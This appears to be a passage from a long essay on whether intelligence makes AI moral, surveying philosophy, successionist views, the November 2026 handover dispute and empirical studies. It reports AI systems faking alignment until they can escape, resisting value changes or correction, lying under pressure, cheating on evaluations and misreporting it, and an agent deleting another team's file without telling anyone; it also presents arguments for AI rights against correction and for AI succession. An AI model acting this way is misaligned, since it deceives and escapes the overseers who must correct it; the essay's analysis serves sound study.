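Dung reports that in the 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 percent of the specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27 percent of the specialists would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). Dung says realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the real share is probably smaller. In addition, many internalists claim only that moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might not meet that condition.

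Dung grants the strongest version of internalism for the sake of argument, but thinks it still does not help. If a superintelligence tells us that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists can say, as they do of the amoralist, that it was not sincerely making a moral judgment. Dung calls this "not comforting." Internalism limits how we may describe such a machine, but someone could still build it.

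A realist could reply that such a machine would be missing a moral truth, and so would be less intelligent than it could be. That would save the second premise by giving up the idea that skill at prediction and planning is enough. But the machine would be just as powerful without the missing insight.

If moral realism is true and internalism is false, a superintelligence could know what is right and not care. Its knowledge might still be useful to us if it had some reason to share it honestly. Intelligence would also improve its conduct if it already had a lasting wish to do what is right, whatever that turned out to be, much as a conscientious doctor becomes better by learning more. But that wish would have to come from its makers or its training.

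If internalism is true and realism is false, a superintelligence would be moved by whatever moral judgments it made, but no independent truth would bring those judgments closer to ours. R. M. Hare thought that judging that everyone ought to do something means accepting a command that applies to oneself. On his view, a paperclip maximizer might sincerely judge that everyone ought to make paperclips. It would then be as conscientious as Darwin's bees, and as hard to persuade otherwise.

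### Whether learning separates knowledge from values

Dung also argues from how engineers train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward its designers have defined. Designers can choose almost any reward, and the system can become very good at earning it. Programs trained on video games have learned to collect points forever by moving in circles instead of playing the game as intended. Such programs become more skilled while their aim remains pointless. Dung leaves open whether designers could use just any reward to train the much wider abilities of a superintelligence.

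In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) argues that the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, does not apply to language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, because they learn knowledge and values together from human writing. If a user types "Killing innocent people is," the model will almost certainly continue with a word such as "wrong," since people rarely write anything else there. Heylighen says that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory would never suggest human flesh as a raw material.

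Heylighen also argues that any intelligence with one goal and no other values would have to consider an endless list of possible obstacles, from termites and rust to meteorites, and an endless list of ways to deal with each. Philosophers and AI researchers call the difficulty of picking out what is relevant the frame problem. Heylighen believes that humans and language models escape it because many overlapping values direct their attention to a few sensible options. On this view, the paperclip maximizer would never make enough progress to threaten anyone.

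Heylighen is right that no agent can consider everything, but a sense of what is relevant need not be a moral sense. An experienced burglar notices the unlocked window and the barking dog without considering every irrelevant possibility, but this skill doesn't make him more honest. Programs that play chess or Go have winning as their only goal, and they learn which moves look promising in games that can unfold in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe. Heylighen could answer that a board game is a closed world, but these programs still show that an agent can learn to ignore useless options without having many values.

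Heylighen also views human writing too favorably. He thinks it highly unlikely that the texts contain plans for murder or theft, but crime novels, histories and court records are full of them. A model that learns from these texts learns how villains think as well as how decent people do, and a user who asks for the next chapter of a thriller may want the villain. Dung adds that commercial language models also undergo reinforcement learning after learning from text, so their aims need not come only from human authors. Heylighen gives a good reason to expect some human values in systems built this way, but his evidence is limited to one of the many possible methods of building AI that the orthogonality thesis covers.

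### Natural alignment and the "Psychopathy Pill"

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya uses "natural alignment" to mean that an AI shares our values without being forced to. She thinks this might happen if moral realism is true, or through convergent evolution, in which unrelated species develop similar traits because they face similar problems, as sharks and dolphins both developed streamlined bodies. Any social species is likely to develop a rule against killing members of its own group, since groups without one tend to die out. AIs might similarly adopt norms of cooperation, either because they have absorbed ours or because the norms help them.

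Sekatskaya does not claim this would be certain. She notes that recognizing an obligation does not force anyone to fulfil it, and that norms of cooperation are rational only while cooperation benefits everyone involved. Like the cooperation Kropotkin described, a rule against killing members of one's own group need not protect outsiders.

A self-improving AI could also delete whatever moral sense it had. Sekatskaya explains why it might not by imagining a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us from caring about babies and perhaps make us enjoy killing them. Most people would refuse it, even for a large reward and with no risk of punishment, because they care about babies now. An AI that truly cared about people would have the same reason to keep caring.

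This is a good argument, and Häggström and Dung use the same one about paperclips. An agent judges a change of goals by the goals it already has, so a kind agent will try to stay kind and a paperclip maximizer will try to remain one. The example explains how a superintelligence could stay benevolent, but not how it would become benevolent.

Sekatskaya argues that while people threaten to retrain or delete AIs for disobedience, AIs will only pretend to accept human values until they can escape. She therefore proposes a social contract that benefits both sides and legal rights for AIs, including protection from changes they have not consented to. Such rights might help an AI with good values to keep them, but they would also stop people from correcting an AI with bad values.

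### Whether a good superintelligence would be safe for us

Even if all the premises held, a superintelligence that did what was right might not spare us. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, though they do not advocate it. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which the true morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that followed it would turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which Bostrom calls "hedonium." Human brains would be very inefficient by comparison, so the superintelligence would convert us too.

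Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the superintelligence would leave the Milky Way to us and convert the rest of the accessible universe, which contains about a hundred billion galaxies. Giving up one galaxy would be a tiny sacrifice by the superintelligence's own standard. But we could impose this compromise only if we could still choose the machine's values. If the first three premises were all true, we could not, because the superintelligence would follow the true morality whatever we had asked for.

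Other moral theories are less threatening. If it is wrong to kill people who want to live, whatever the benefit to others, then a superintelligence that follows moral truth would not kill us. Nobody knows which theory is true, if any is, so people who expect to be safe because a superintelligence would follow moral truth are assuming that a theory of this kind is true.

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026), in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, tested a related worry on existing language models. They wrote three "constitutions," or lists of principles. One described a virtuous agent in Aristotle's sense, which pursues excellence with honesty, courage and justice, and has autonomy and a sense of its own worth. Another drew on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" to describe a subordinate agent that accepts the goals humans set for it. The third was a general list of helpful and harmless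 behaviour. The researchers had a model criticize and revise draft answers to fit each constitution, then trained models on the revised answers.

They measured two kinds of risk. One was ordinary misuse, such as helping with weapons, cybercrime or bullying. The other was behaviour that would be dangerous in an extremely powerful AI, such as seeking more resources or freedom from human monitoring, or refusing to back down.

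| Constitution | Behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful AI | Help with ordinary misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | Rose as training increased | Especially low |
| Subordinate | Lowest of the three | Highest of the three |
| General | Did not rise as training increased | Fell with training |

The subordinate models obeyed people, including those with bad intentions. The virtuous models were better at refusing to do harm but also more inclined to resist human control. Del Pinal and colleagues conclude that reducing one danger tends to increase the other.

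The researchers built part of this result into the experiment. Their virtuous constitution explicitly valued autonomy and self-worth, so models trained on it unsurprisingly wanted less supervision. A constitution that gave more weight to humility might have had a different effect. The models were also far from superintelligent and had learned one idea of virtue without discovering any moral truths.

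The experiment still raises a practical difficulty for anyone who expects a good superintelligence to be safe. A truly good agent would sometimes be right to disobey, as an honest clerk is right to refuse an order to forge a will. But people may be unable to tell whether an agent that refuses is truly good or merely convinced that it is. If they allow both kinds of agent to resist correction, they are safe from the second only if it happens to be right.

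## Who holds the belief about AI today

Philosophers disagree about whether a superintelligence would be moral. Myers and Everett ran nine pre-registered studies of what ordinary people expect, with 3,895 mainly British participants. On the whole, participants expected a more intelligent AI to understand morality better and to care more about acting on it.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

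In Study 1a, each participant read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. The text said that experts had found the agent extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality, and asked participants to assume that the experts were right. Participants then rated the agent on scales from 1 to 7. Study 1b described a change instead. Tom began with very low intelligence and took a pill that raised it to a superhuman level, while a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Participants rated the agent before and after. (In both studies, other participants read about a difference in morality.)

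These two studies defined intelligence broadly, as including the ability to understand the world. In Studies 2a and 2b, Myers and Everett told participants to think only of the agent's ability to achieve its goals, which is close to Bostrom's definition. They asked separately about moral competence (understanding morality) and moral motivation (caring about it). In Study 3, participants moved a slider to show how much they thought a jump in intelligence would change each trait.

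The table uses two measures of effect size. Partial eta squared (ηp²) is the share of the variation in ratings that a difference in intelligence explains, after excluding the variation that other factors explain. Cohen's *d* measures a change in units of standard deviations, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Study | People | Effect of higher intelligence on expected morality | Effect on how dangerous the AI seemed |
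|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 695 | ηp² = 0.11 | None |
| 1b | 739 | Up 0.22 points for Tom, and 0.89 points more than that for OmegaAI | No reduction |
| 2a | 353 | Competence: ηp² = 0.50; motivation: ηp² = 0.16 | None |
| 2b | 362 | Competence: up roughly 2.5 points for both; motivation: *d* = 0.56 for Tom, 1.07 for OmegaAI | Slightly lower (*d* = −0.17) |
| 3 | 365 | Competence: *d* = 1.25 for both; motivation: *d* = 0.89 for Tom, 0.92 for OmegaAI | Higher (*d* = 0.46) |

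The result of Study 1b is surprising, since a link between intelligence and morality is more plausible in humans than in machines. Myers and Everett suggest that people think of human morality as instinctive, but expect a machine to have to work out what is right. However, the difference is not consistent. Participants in Study 3, when asked directly how much morality would change, gave similar answers for Tom and OmegaAI.

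An agent of very low intelligence may seem too dim to have any morality, which could explain part of the rise in Study 1b. But in two pilot studies the AI started at about the level of current models, and participants still expected it to become more moral. Another possible explanation is the halo effect, the tendency to assume that someone with one good quality has others. Myers and Everett doubt that this explains everything, because participants expected competence to rise more than motivation. Participants may also have trusted an AI's developers to make it ethical, but the descriptions credited the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone.

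Whether people associate greater intelligence with better morals also depends on where the intelligence comes from. Myers and Everett cite a 2022 study by Koverola and colleagues in which people associated superhuman intelligence with immorality when humans had gained it through brain technology.

Participants who expected an intelligent AI to be moral did not necessarily expect it to be safe. In Study 3, they thought that a jump in intelligence would make OmegaAI both more trustworthy (*d* = 0.78) and more dangerous. People can hold both views, just as they may trust a skilled surgeon and still know how much harm she could do. Myers and Everett suggest that intelligence increases the harm an AI could do but also makes people think its motives are better, and that these two effects partly cancel out. Most participants probably held something like the weaker versions of the belief, in which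 intelligence tends to make a being morally better but doesn't guarantee it.

### People who expect AI to be good to us

Several prominent people give reasons for expecting a superintelligence to treat humans well. Alan Thompson's argument from gifted children relies on intelligence alone, but most of the other arguments also depend on something besides intelligence.

In a television interview in April 2023, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, proposed building an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe. He thought it would be unlikely to wipe out humans because we are "an interesting part of the universe." Engineers would have to give the AI this goal, so his argument does not show that intelligence alone would make it spare us. Being interested in something also does not mean treating it kindly. An entomologist who finds beetles fascinating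 may pin thousands of them to boards, and a curious AI might want to see how people behave in a famine.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly suggests that humans could remain interesting to advanced AIs because machines cannot easily reproduce our creativity, empathy, ethics and culture. That interest would protect us only until machines learned to reproduce them. But the paper also recommends that people cooperate more with one another and with AIs, so that AIs have better examples to learn from. This proposal would not become obsolete in the same way, because it depends on what AIs learn from us.

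Musk sometimes describes a future in which humans matter little. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he recently repeated his view that superintelligence will make humans "like pet Labradors," though he also supports connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up. *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, by the philosopher Émile Torres (2026), quotes a post from October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader." A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. The AI critic Gary Marcus concluded that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. But the post does not say what should happen to humans after the handover, so Musk could still expect them to survive as pets.

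In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who wrote *A Cosmist Manifesto*, offers a theory of good and evil for any mind and tries to explain why "the good guys usually win." He traces human selfishness to competition between individuals and human self-sacrifice to competition between groups. He says pure individual selection produces tigers, pure group selection produces ants, and a mixture produces humans. More generally, he thinks every mind has to balance a drive to preserve its identity against a drive to go beyond what it has been. A mind becomes rigid if it protects itself too much and grandiose if it transforms itself too much. In his view, evil is a loss of this balance, usually caused by a struggle with others over limited resources.

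On this view, an AI with plenty of resources and no rivals would have little to push it toward evil. But Goertzel's own theory suggests that a superintelligence that kept redesigning itself would be at unusual risk of grandiosity, because it would be transforming itself faster than any human ever has. A balanced mind also might not care about us, just as a cattle farmer can be secure, open to change and at peace with himself and still send his cattle to slaughter.

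Goertzel rejects the orthogonality thesis. In the chapter titles of his debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira, the thesis is "dishonest" and alignment, the work of giving AI the values people want, is "just good parenting." As in 2010, he seems to think an AI's morals depend on how people raise it as well as on its intelligence.

In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) proposes a similar-sounding "principle of increasing morality," based on sentience, the capacity to feel, rather than intelligence. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) Under this principle, a more sentient being could have a more elevated morality, including more compassion, fairness and care for the weak. Van Belle explicitly does not assume that intelligence,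 sentience and morality rise together. He gives the principle only "low" confidence, because power corrupts and an AI could become very powerful without becoming more conscious.

Van Belle has "high" confidence in six of his other seven principles, some worrying and others hopeful. One is that superintelligences would put their own needs above ours. Another is that their morals might vary more than human morals do, so the worst could be more malicious than we can imagine. He is also confident that an AI might treat humans well in the hope that its more powerful successor would treat it the same way. The AI would have this motive only if it expected a successor it could not prevent or control, and thought its example would influence that successor. Van Belle also hopes that an AI would value human experiences it could not have, such as enjoying a meal or having one's heart broken. He admits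 that being valued can be dangerous, since some people value pigs mainly for their meat and sharks for their fins.

Engineers may also rely on a version of the belief without stating it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) criticizes the usual approach to building AI for its "implicit bet" that making systems more capable will eventually make them cooperative, just as it has made them better at reasoning and writing code. The paper argues that cooperation is not a skill that one mind can have by itself, because it depends on how several minds respond to one another. The experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma support this, since even the high scorers cooperated much less when another round became less likely.

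### People who think AI should replace us

Successionists hold that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Their view does not require AI to be kind to us, and many of them would not regard our extinction as a failure. Hans Moravec similarly welcomed robots as humanity's children.

The best-known successionist is Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner and pioneer of reinforcement learning. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession." Asked about human extinction, he said that if humans were really holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK." *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) quotes this remark and Sutton's view that people should prepare for the succession but not fear it. The Google co-founder Larry Page has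 reportedly gone further, dismissing efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist."

Sutton's claim that succession is inevitable does not show that it would be good, just as Spencer could not show that conduct was better by showing that it was more evolved. Sutton's answer about extinction does address whether succession would be good, but it depends on the universe being better without us. To judge that, people would need to know what the machines would do with the universe and whether they could enjoy or value anything, and neither can be inferred from the machines' high intelligence.

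Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, divides successionists into accelerationists and utilitarians. Accelerationists think that evolution favours greater intelligence and that people should not stand in its way. Guillaume Verdon, for example, has said that people should follow the "will of the universe." Utilitarians care about the total amount of well-being, and may think that AIs could have much more of it than humans. Hendrycks cites estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 5 percent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because they think AI will be fitter for survival, and that about another 10 percent would accept it because they think AI will be morally superior. Hendrycks does not mention a survey behind these figures.

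The second group in Critch's estimate comes closest to believing that intelligence improves morality, but it has to explain why morally superior beings would let humans die out. Tsiolkovsky's explanation was compassion, and a utilitarian could answer that our resources would support much happier minds. Others might think that a being willing to let us die for either reason was morally worse than we are.

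Hendrycks considers utilitarians more dangerous than accelerationists because they seem compassionate and can argue for their views openly. He admits that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction, but he thinks some might accept a risk of it for the sake of enormous future happiness. He imagines the public voting to keep humans in control of every part of society, and suggests that utilitarians who thought AIs would govern better might then release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks argues that letting such people guide AI would be undemocratic, since the vast majority of the public rejects their theory.

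Hendrycks's evidence that this might happen is mixed. He names several people at AI companies and lists whom they have married or shared a house with, which is weak evidence of what they believe. His direct quotations are more informative. Matthew Adelstein, who was unsure about the orthogonality thesis in 2023, has since argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they would be more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Even if Adelstein is right, the AIs would also have to act on those answers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, has written that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover." But Hendrycks acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with a democracy.

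Defenders of utilitarianism reply that Hendrycks rejects the theory mainly because he dislikes where it leads. Slaveholders would also have disliked being told that their slaves' happiness counted as much as their own, and they would have been wrong to reject the theory for that reason. The defenders also criticize Hendrycks's alternative, Eigenism, which gives more weight to the well-being of people one is more closely connected to. Many people feel closer to members of their own race or sex, so Eigenism might seem to justify racism and sexism.

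The reply is right that an unwelcome conclusion does not by itself refute a theory. But slaveholders were defending their power over other people, whereas people who object to extinction want to stay alive. Someone can think that everyone's happiness counts equally and still think it wrong to kill people to create happier beings. The public can also decide that nobody may risk its survival without first settling the dispute between utilitarians and Eigenists.

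Torres thinks the word "successionism" misleads people. Torres's *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) quotes a definition from the news site Vox, in which successionists believe that AIs could become "our moral superiors" and that aligning them with human values would be wrong. According to Torres, many influential people in Silicon Valley reject this view but still want a new species to replace us, provided it consists of transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. The distinction would matter a great deal to people who expected to be uploaded, but everyone else might be no better off being replaced by former humans than by machines.

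### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of rival AI companies argued publicly about whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills reported in Axios on 25 November that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give such systems authority, and in many cases should, instead of fighting to keep control. She cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. She also described a slide from several years earlier, disclosed in a lawsuit, that summed up Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box."

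According to Mills, supporters of a handover to AI argue that once it can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control would be irrational or even unethical. They compare this with self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer.

Mills connected this view with earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February 2026, Amodei told *The New York Times* that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, perhaps drawing on human values. But he also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson added that Amodei has often called for human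 control and that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes." He compared the question with old arguments about autocracy and said greater efficiency would not justify giving up self-determination. He also accused Axios of confusing AI that governs society with AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks.

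Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future," and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea." Neither named Anthropic. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him, according to *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026).

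As Castro notes, the executives may disagree less than they sound. Amodei, Altman and Wang all say that people should stay in control, and their companies all build systems that do more and more work without human help. They also have commercial reasons to reassure the public. Anthropic had listed on the stock market the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately worry about a public backlash. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, told her that many people in AI safety expect a handover, but not all of them think it would be good.

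Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is useful, but many tasks together can amount to governing. A city that lets an AI decide which patients get the next free hospital bed has given it a task. If the city also lets AIs choose which schools to close, which streets to police and whom to hire, the AIs may be governing the city even though nobody voted for that. People would need to consider how much control they had given up in total, as well as whether each decision seemed reasonable.

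### Intelligence, training and oversight

Mills does not report anyone at Anthropic arguing that intelligence alone would make an AI benevolent. The argument from self-driving cars relies instead on a record of good performance. People largely agree about what counts as safe driving, they can count the crashes, and regulators can take a bad car off the road. A car's ability to prove theorems would give people no further reason to trust it. Governing is harder to judge, because people disagree about what counts as a good result and may wait decades to see one. A government that has handed its powers to an AI may also be unable to take them back.

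Even a long record under human supervision doesn't show how an AI would behave without it. If an AI has made 3,000 supervised decisions without a serious failure, and the decisions are independent and equally risky, people can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 decisions. But that figure applies only while the conditions stay the same, and a full handover would remove people's ability to correct the AI. An AI that behaved well only because people could correct it would have the same record as one that cared about them.

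Participants in Myers and Everett's third study seem to have understood that motives matter. Those who expected a greater rise in the agent's moral motivation also expected a greater rise in its trustworthiness. When the researchers controlled for expected motivation, participants who expected a greater rise in moral competence tended to trust the agent slightly less. This makes sense, because a swindler can also use moral knowledge. The weakness in the participants' reasoning was that they inferred good motives from intelligence.

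According to Myers and Everett, more capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgments today, but largely because developers have worked hard to train and test them. Anthropic, which says it trains Claude not to undermine oversight, also assumes that intelligence is not enough. People who credit intelligence may be roughly right about how current models behave but wrong about why, and Myers and Everett worry that they will demand less of the safety work behind that behavior. If a company cut back on that work, or someone retrained a model to remove its safeguards, the model could remain just as intelligent, and people who trusted it for its intelligence would see no reason to stop.

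## Whether more capable AI models behave better

People who expect intelligent machines to be good no longer have to argue only from humans or imagined superintelligences, because researchers can test existing AI models. Some tests compare a model's answers to moral dilemmas with people's answers. Others give the model a task with a tempting shortcut and record whether it takes it. These tests measure different things, since a model could know the rules and still break them. The amount of damage a model could do when it behaves badly also matters, because one serious violation can do more harm than many minor ones.

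### Agreement with human moral judgments

The best evidence that more capable models understand morality better comes from dilemmas about self-driving cars. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tested 75 versions of language models on similar dilemmas. They ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training.

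The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the victims' ages, how many there were, and whether they were crossing the road legally. For each factor, Takemoto calculated how much a change in it altered the model's choices when everything else stayed the same. This gave nine numbers for each model, to compare with the same nine numbers for people. The distance between a model and people is

D = √Σ (mᵢ − hᵢ)², summed over the nine factors,

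where mᵢ is the effect of factor *i* on the model's choices and hᵢ is its effect on people's choices.

Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to S⁻⁰·¹⁰, where S is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large was about 21 percent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would take about a thousand times as many parameters. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to people, especially among the smaller models. An earlier study with fewer models, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found the same pattern. Meta's Llama models with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for models with 1 to 3 billion.

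A shorter distance means more agreement with people, which is not always an improvement. Moral Machine participants tended to spare people of high social status over those of low status, and fit people over fat people. A model that gave every life equal weight would therefore score worse on these factors than one that shared the bias. The test measures how closely a model's choices match what people think is right, which is one kind of moral knowledge. Nobody is at risk when the model answers, so the test gives little information about how the model behaves.

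Training could also explain part of the result. Takemoto mostly tested models that developers had already trained to follow instructions, because models without this training often give unusable answers. A company that can afford to build a very large model can also afford to spend more on training it to behave well. Takemoto used release dates as a stand-in for better training methods and found that they made no difference after accounting for size. But 95 percent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, and a release date can't show whether a company worked harder on its largest model than on a small one it released the same day.

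Still, the pattern mostly held within families of models from the same developer, which were probably trained in similar ways. Larger models learn more about almost everything that people write about, and morality would be a surprising exception. The first of the four steps, from intelligence to moral knowledge, therefore seems fairly well supported for language models, at least if moral knowledge means knowing what people think about morality.

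### Science fiction and the paperclip maximizer

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, argue that this kind of evidence challenges the orthogonality thesis. They had a language model recall decisions that robots and AIs face in 824 works, mostly science fiction, and invent alternatives. Three people then judged 264 possible answers to 51 of these dilemmas. The main results cover only the 189 answers that all three agreed on, which leaves out the hardest cases. The researchers tested one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, with and without a constitution in its instructions.

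| Source of the judgments | Agreement with the three people |
|---|---|
| Decisions the machines make in the fiction | 21.2% |
| Random guessing | 52.4% |
| Gemini without a constitution | 79.4% |
| Gemini with the best constitution for normal use | 95.8% |
| Gemini without a constitution, told to reverse good and bad | 23.3% |

One dilemma cast the model as Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, free to turn all atoms into paperclips, including those in people. When given a constitution, Gemini approved of stopping to ask its creators whether this was ethical, and rejected making paperclips at any cost. Sermanet and colleagues conclude that general intelligence naturally brings common sense. They argue that an AI that misunderstood its instructions as badly as the paperclip maximizer might be powerful in a narrow field but is unlikely to be powerful in general.

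More capable models are probably less likely to misunderstand people, but Bostrom's machine could interpret its makers' intentions correctly and still pursue only paperclip production. Internet training data also includes many discussions of paperclip maximizers, and a model trained on it can predict which answer people want to hear.

The last row of the table counts against their conclusion. When the researchers told Gemini to reverse good and bad, its agreement with people fell far below random guessing. To be wrong that often, it had to use its knowledge of what people approve of. Adding a constitution of about 300,000 characters brought agreement back up to 92.3 percent, even with the instruction to reverse good and bad still in place. Gemini's verdicts changed with its instructions while its abilities stayed the same.

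### Studies that separated ability from values

Several 2025 studies tried to measure ability and values separately. They tested models that are now far behind the best, so their figures don't describe current systems, but their comparisons are still useful.

Many earlier tests of honesty in AI models counted both lies and mistakes as dishonesty. Richard Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark to separate honesty from accuracy. They first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. They then put it under pressure to say something else, for example by making it the publicist for a fraudulent festival and having a customer ask about the fraud. A statement that contradicts the model's own belief counts as a lie, whether or not the belief is true. Across about 1,500 scenarios, larger models held more accurate beliefs but were not more honest. Of the 30 models tested, Grok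 2 lied most often, in 63 percent of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the largest share of honest answers, at only 46.9 percent, though models could also evade the question instead of lying.

The publicist's instructions came from the researchers, so some of these lies may reflect obedience more than a disposition to deceive. But that explanation doesn't support the belief that intelligence improves morals, because a more intelligent employee who lies whenever the boss asks is no more honest than a less intelligent one who does the same.

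*Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, examined what AI models prefer. The researchers made each model choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, and looked for a scale of value that would explain its choices. More capable models chose more consistently. If they preferred A to B and B to C, they were more likely to prefer A to C. But some of their preferences were disturbing. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed.

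Forced choices can make weak leanings look like firm values, because a model must pick an option even when it would otherwise answer "neither." Even so, the study shows that a model's values can become more consistent without becoming better.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues greatly changed how a model behaved with a small amount of training, although nearly everything it knew still came from its earlier training. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and did not tell the user. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For instance, its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AIs should enslave humans. It behaved badly in about 20 percent of its answers to a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o almost never did. The effect disappeared when the training examples contained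 the same code but the user had asked for it to teach a class on computer security, so it apparently depended on the malice implied by the original examples.

Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested whether more reasoning leads to more cooperation in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed*. In one of their games, four players each start with 100 points and can keep them or put them in a common pool. The researchers double the pool and divide it equally, so a player who puts in 100 points gets only 50 back, but the group gains 100. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while o1, a model trained to reason at length, contributed 20 percent of the time.

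GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't by itself show that reasoning caused the difference. But Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason through several steps before it chose, and its cooperation fell by about half. The players had no later rounds in which to benefit from a good reputation, and the reasoning models seem to have calculated that they would earn more by keeping their points. In Takemoto's dilemmas, by contrast, reasoning models agreed with people more. Reasoning can apparently bring a model's moral judgments closer to ours and still lead it to act more selfishly when it has something to gain.

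### Cheating in 2026

Newer studies examine what models do during long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models cybersecurity tasks in which they have to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of letters and numbers. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside those limits, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test.

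Every model AISI checked tried to cheat some of the time, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often than others. AISI infers that how models are trained matters a great deal, including training meant to give them good values. An automated monitor found the cheating and may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher.

AISI also asked the models afterwards about their behaviour. They did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. But in other cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead anyway, much like Austin's diner taking his second ice cream.

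In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often AI agents cheat on more ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each agent's results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up storage space shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

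| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

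These results seem to support the belief. In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 4 Neon third in overall capability, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All three cheated far less than Grok 4.7, and less than the four models with freely downloadable weights that Gray Swan tested, which according to Faisal cheated in 16.6 to 44.1 percent of runs.

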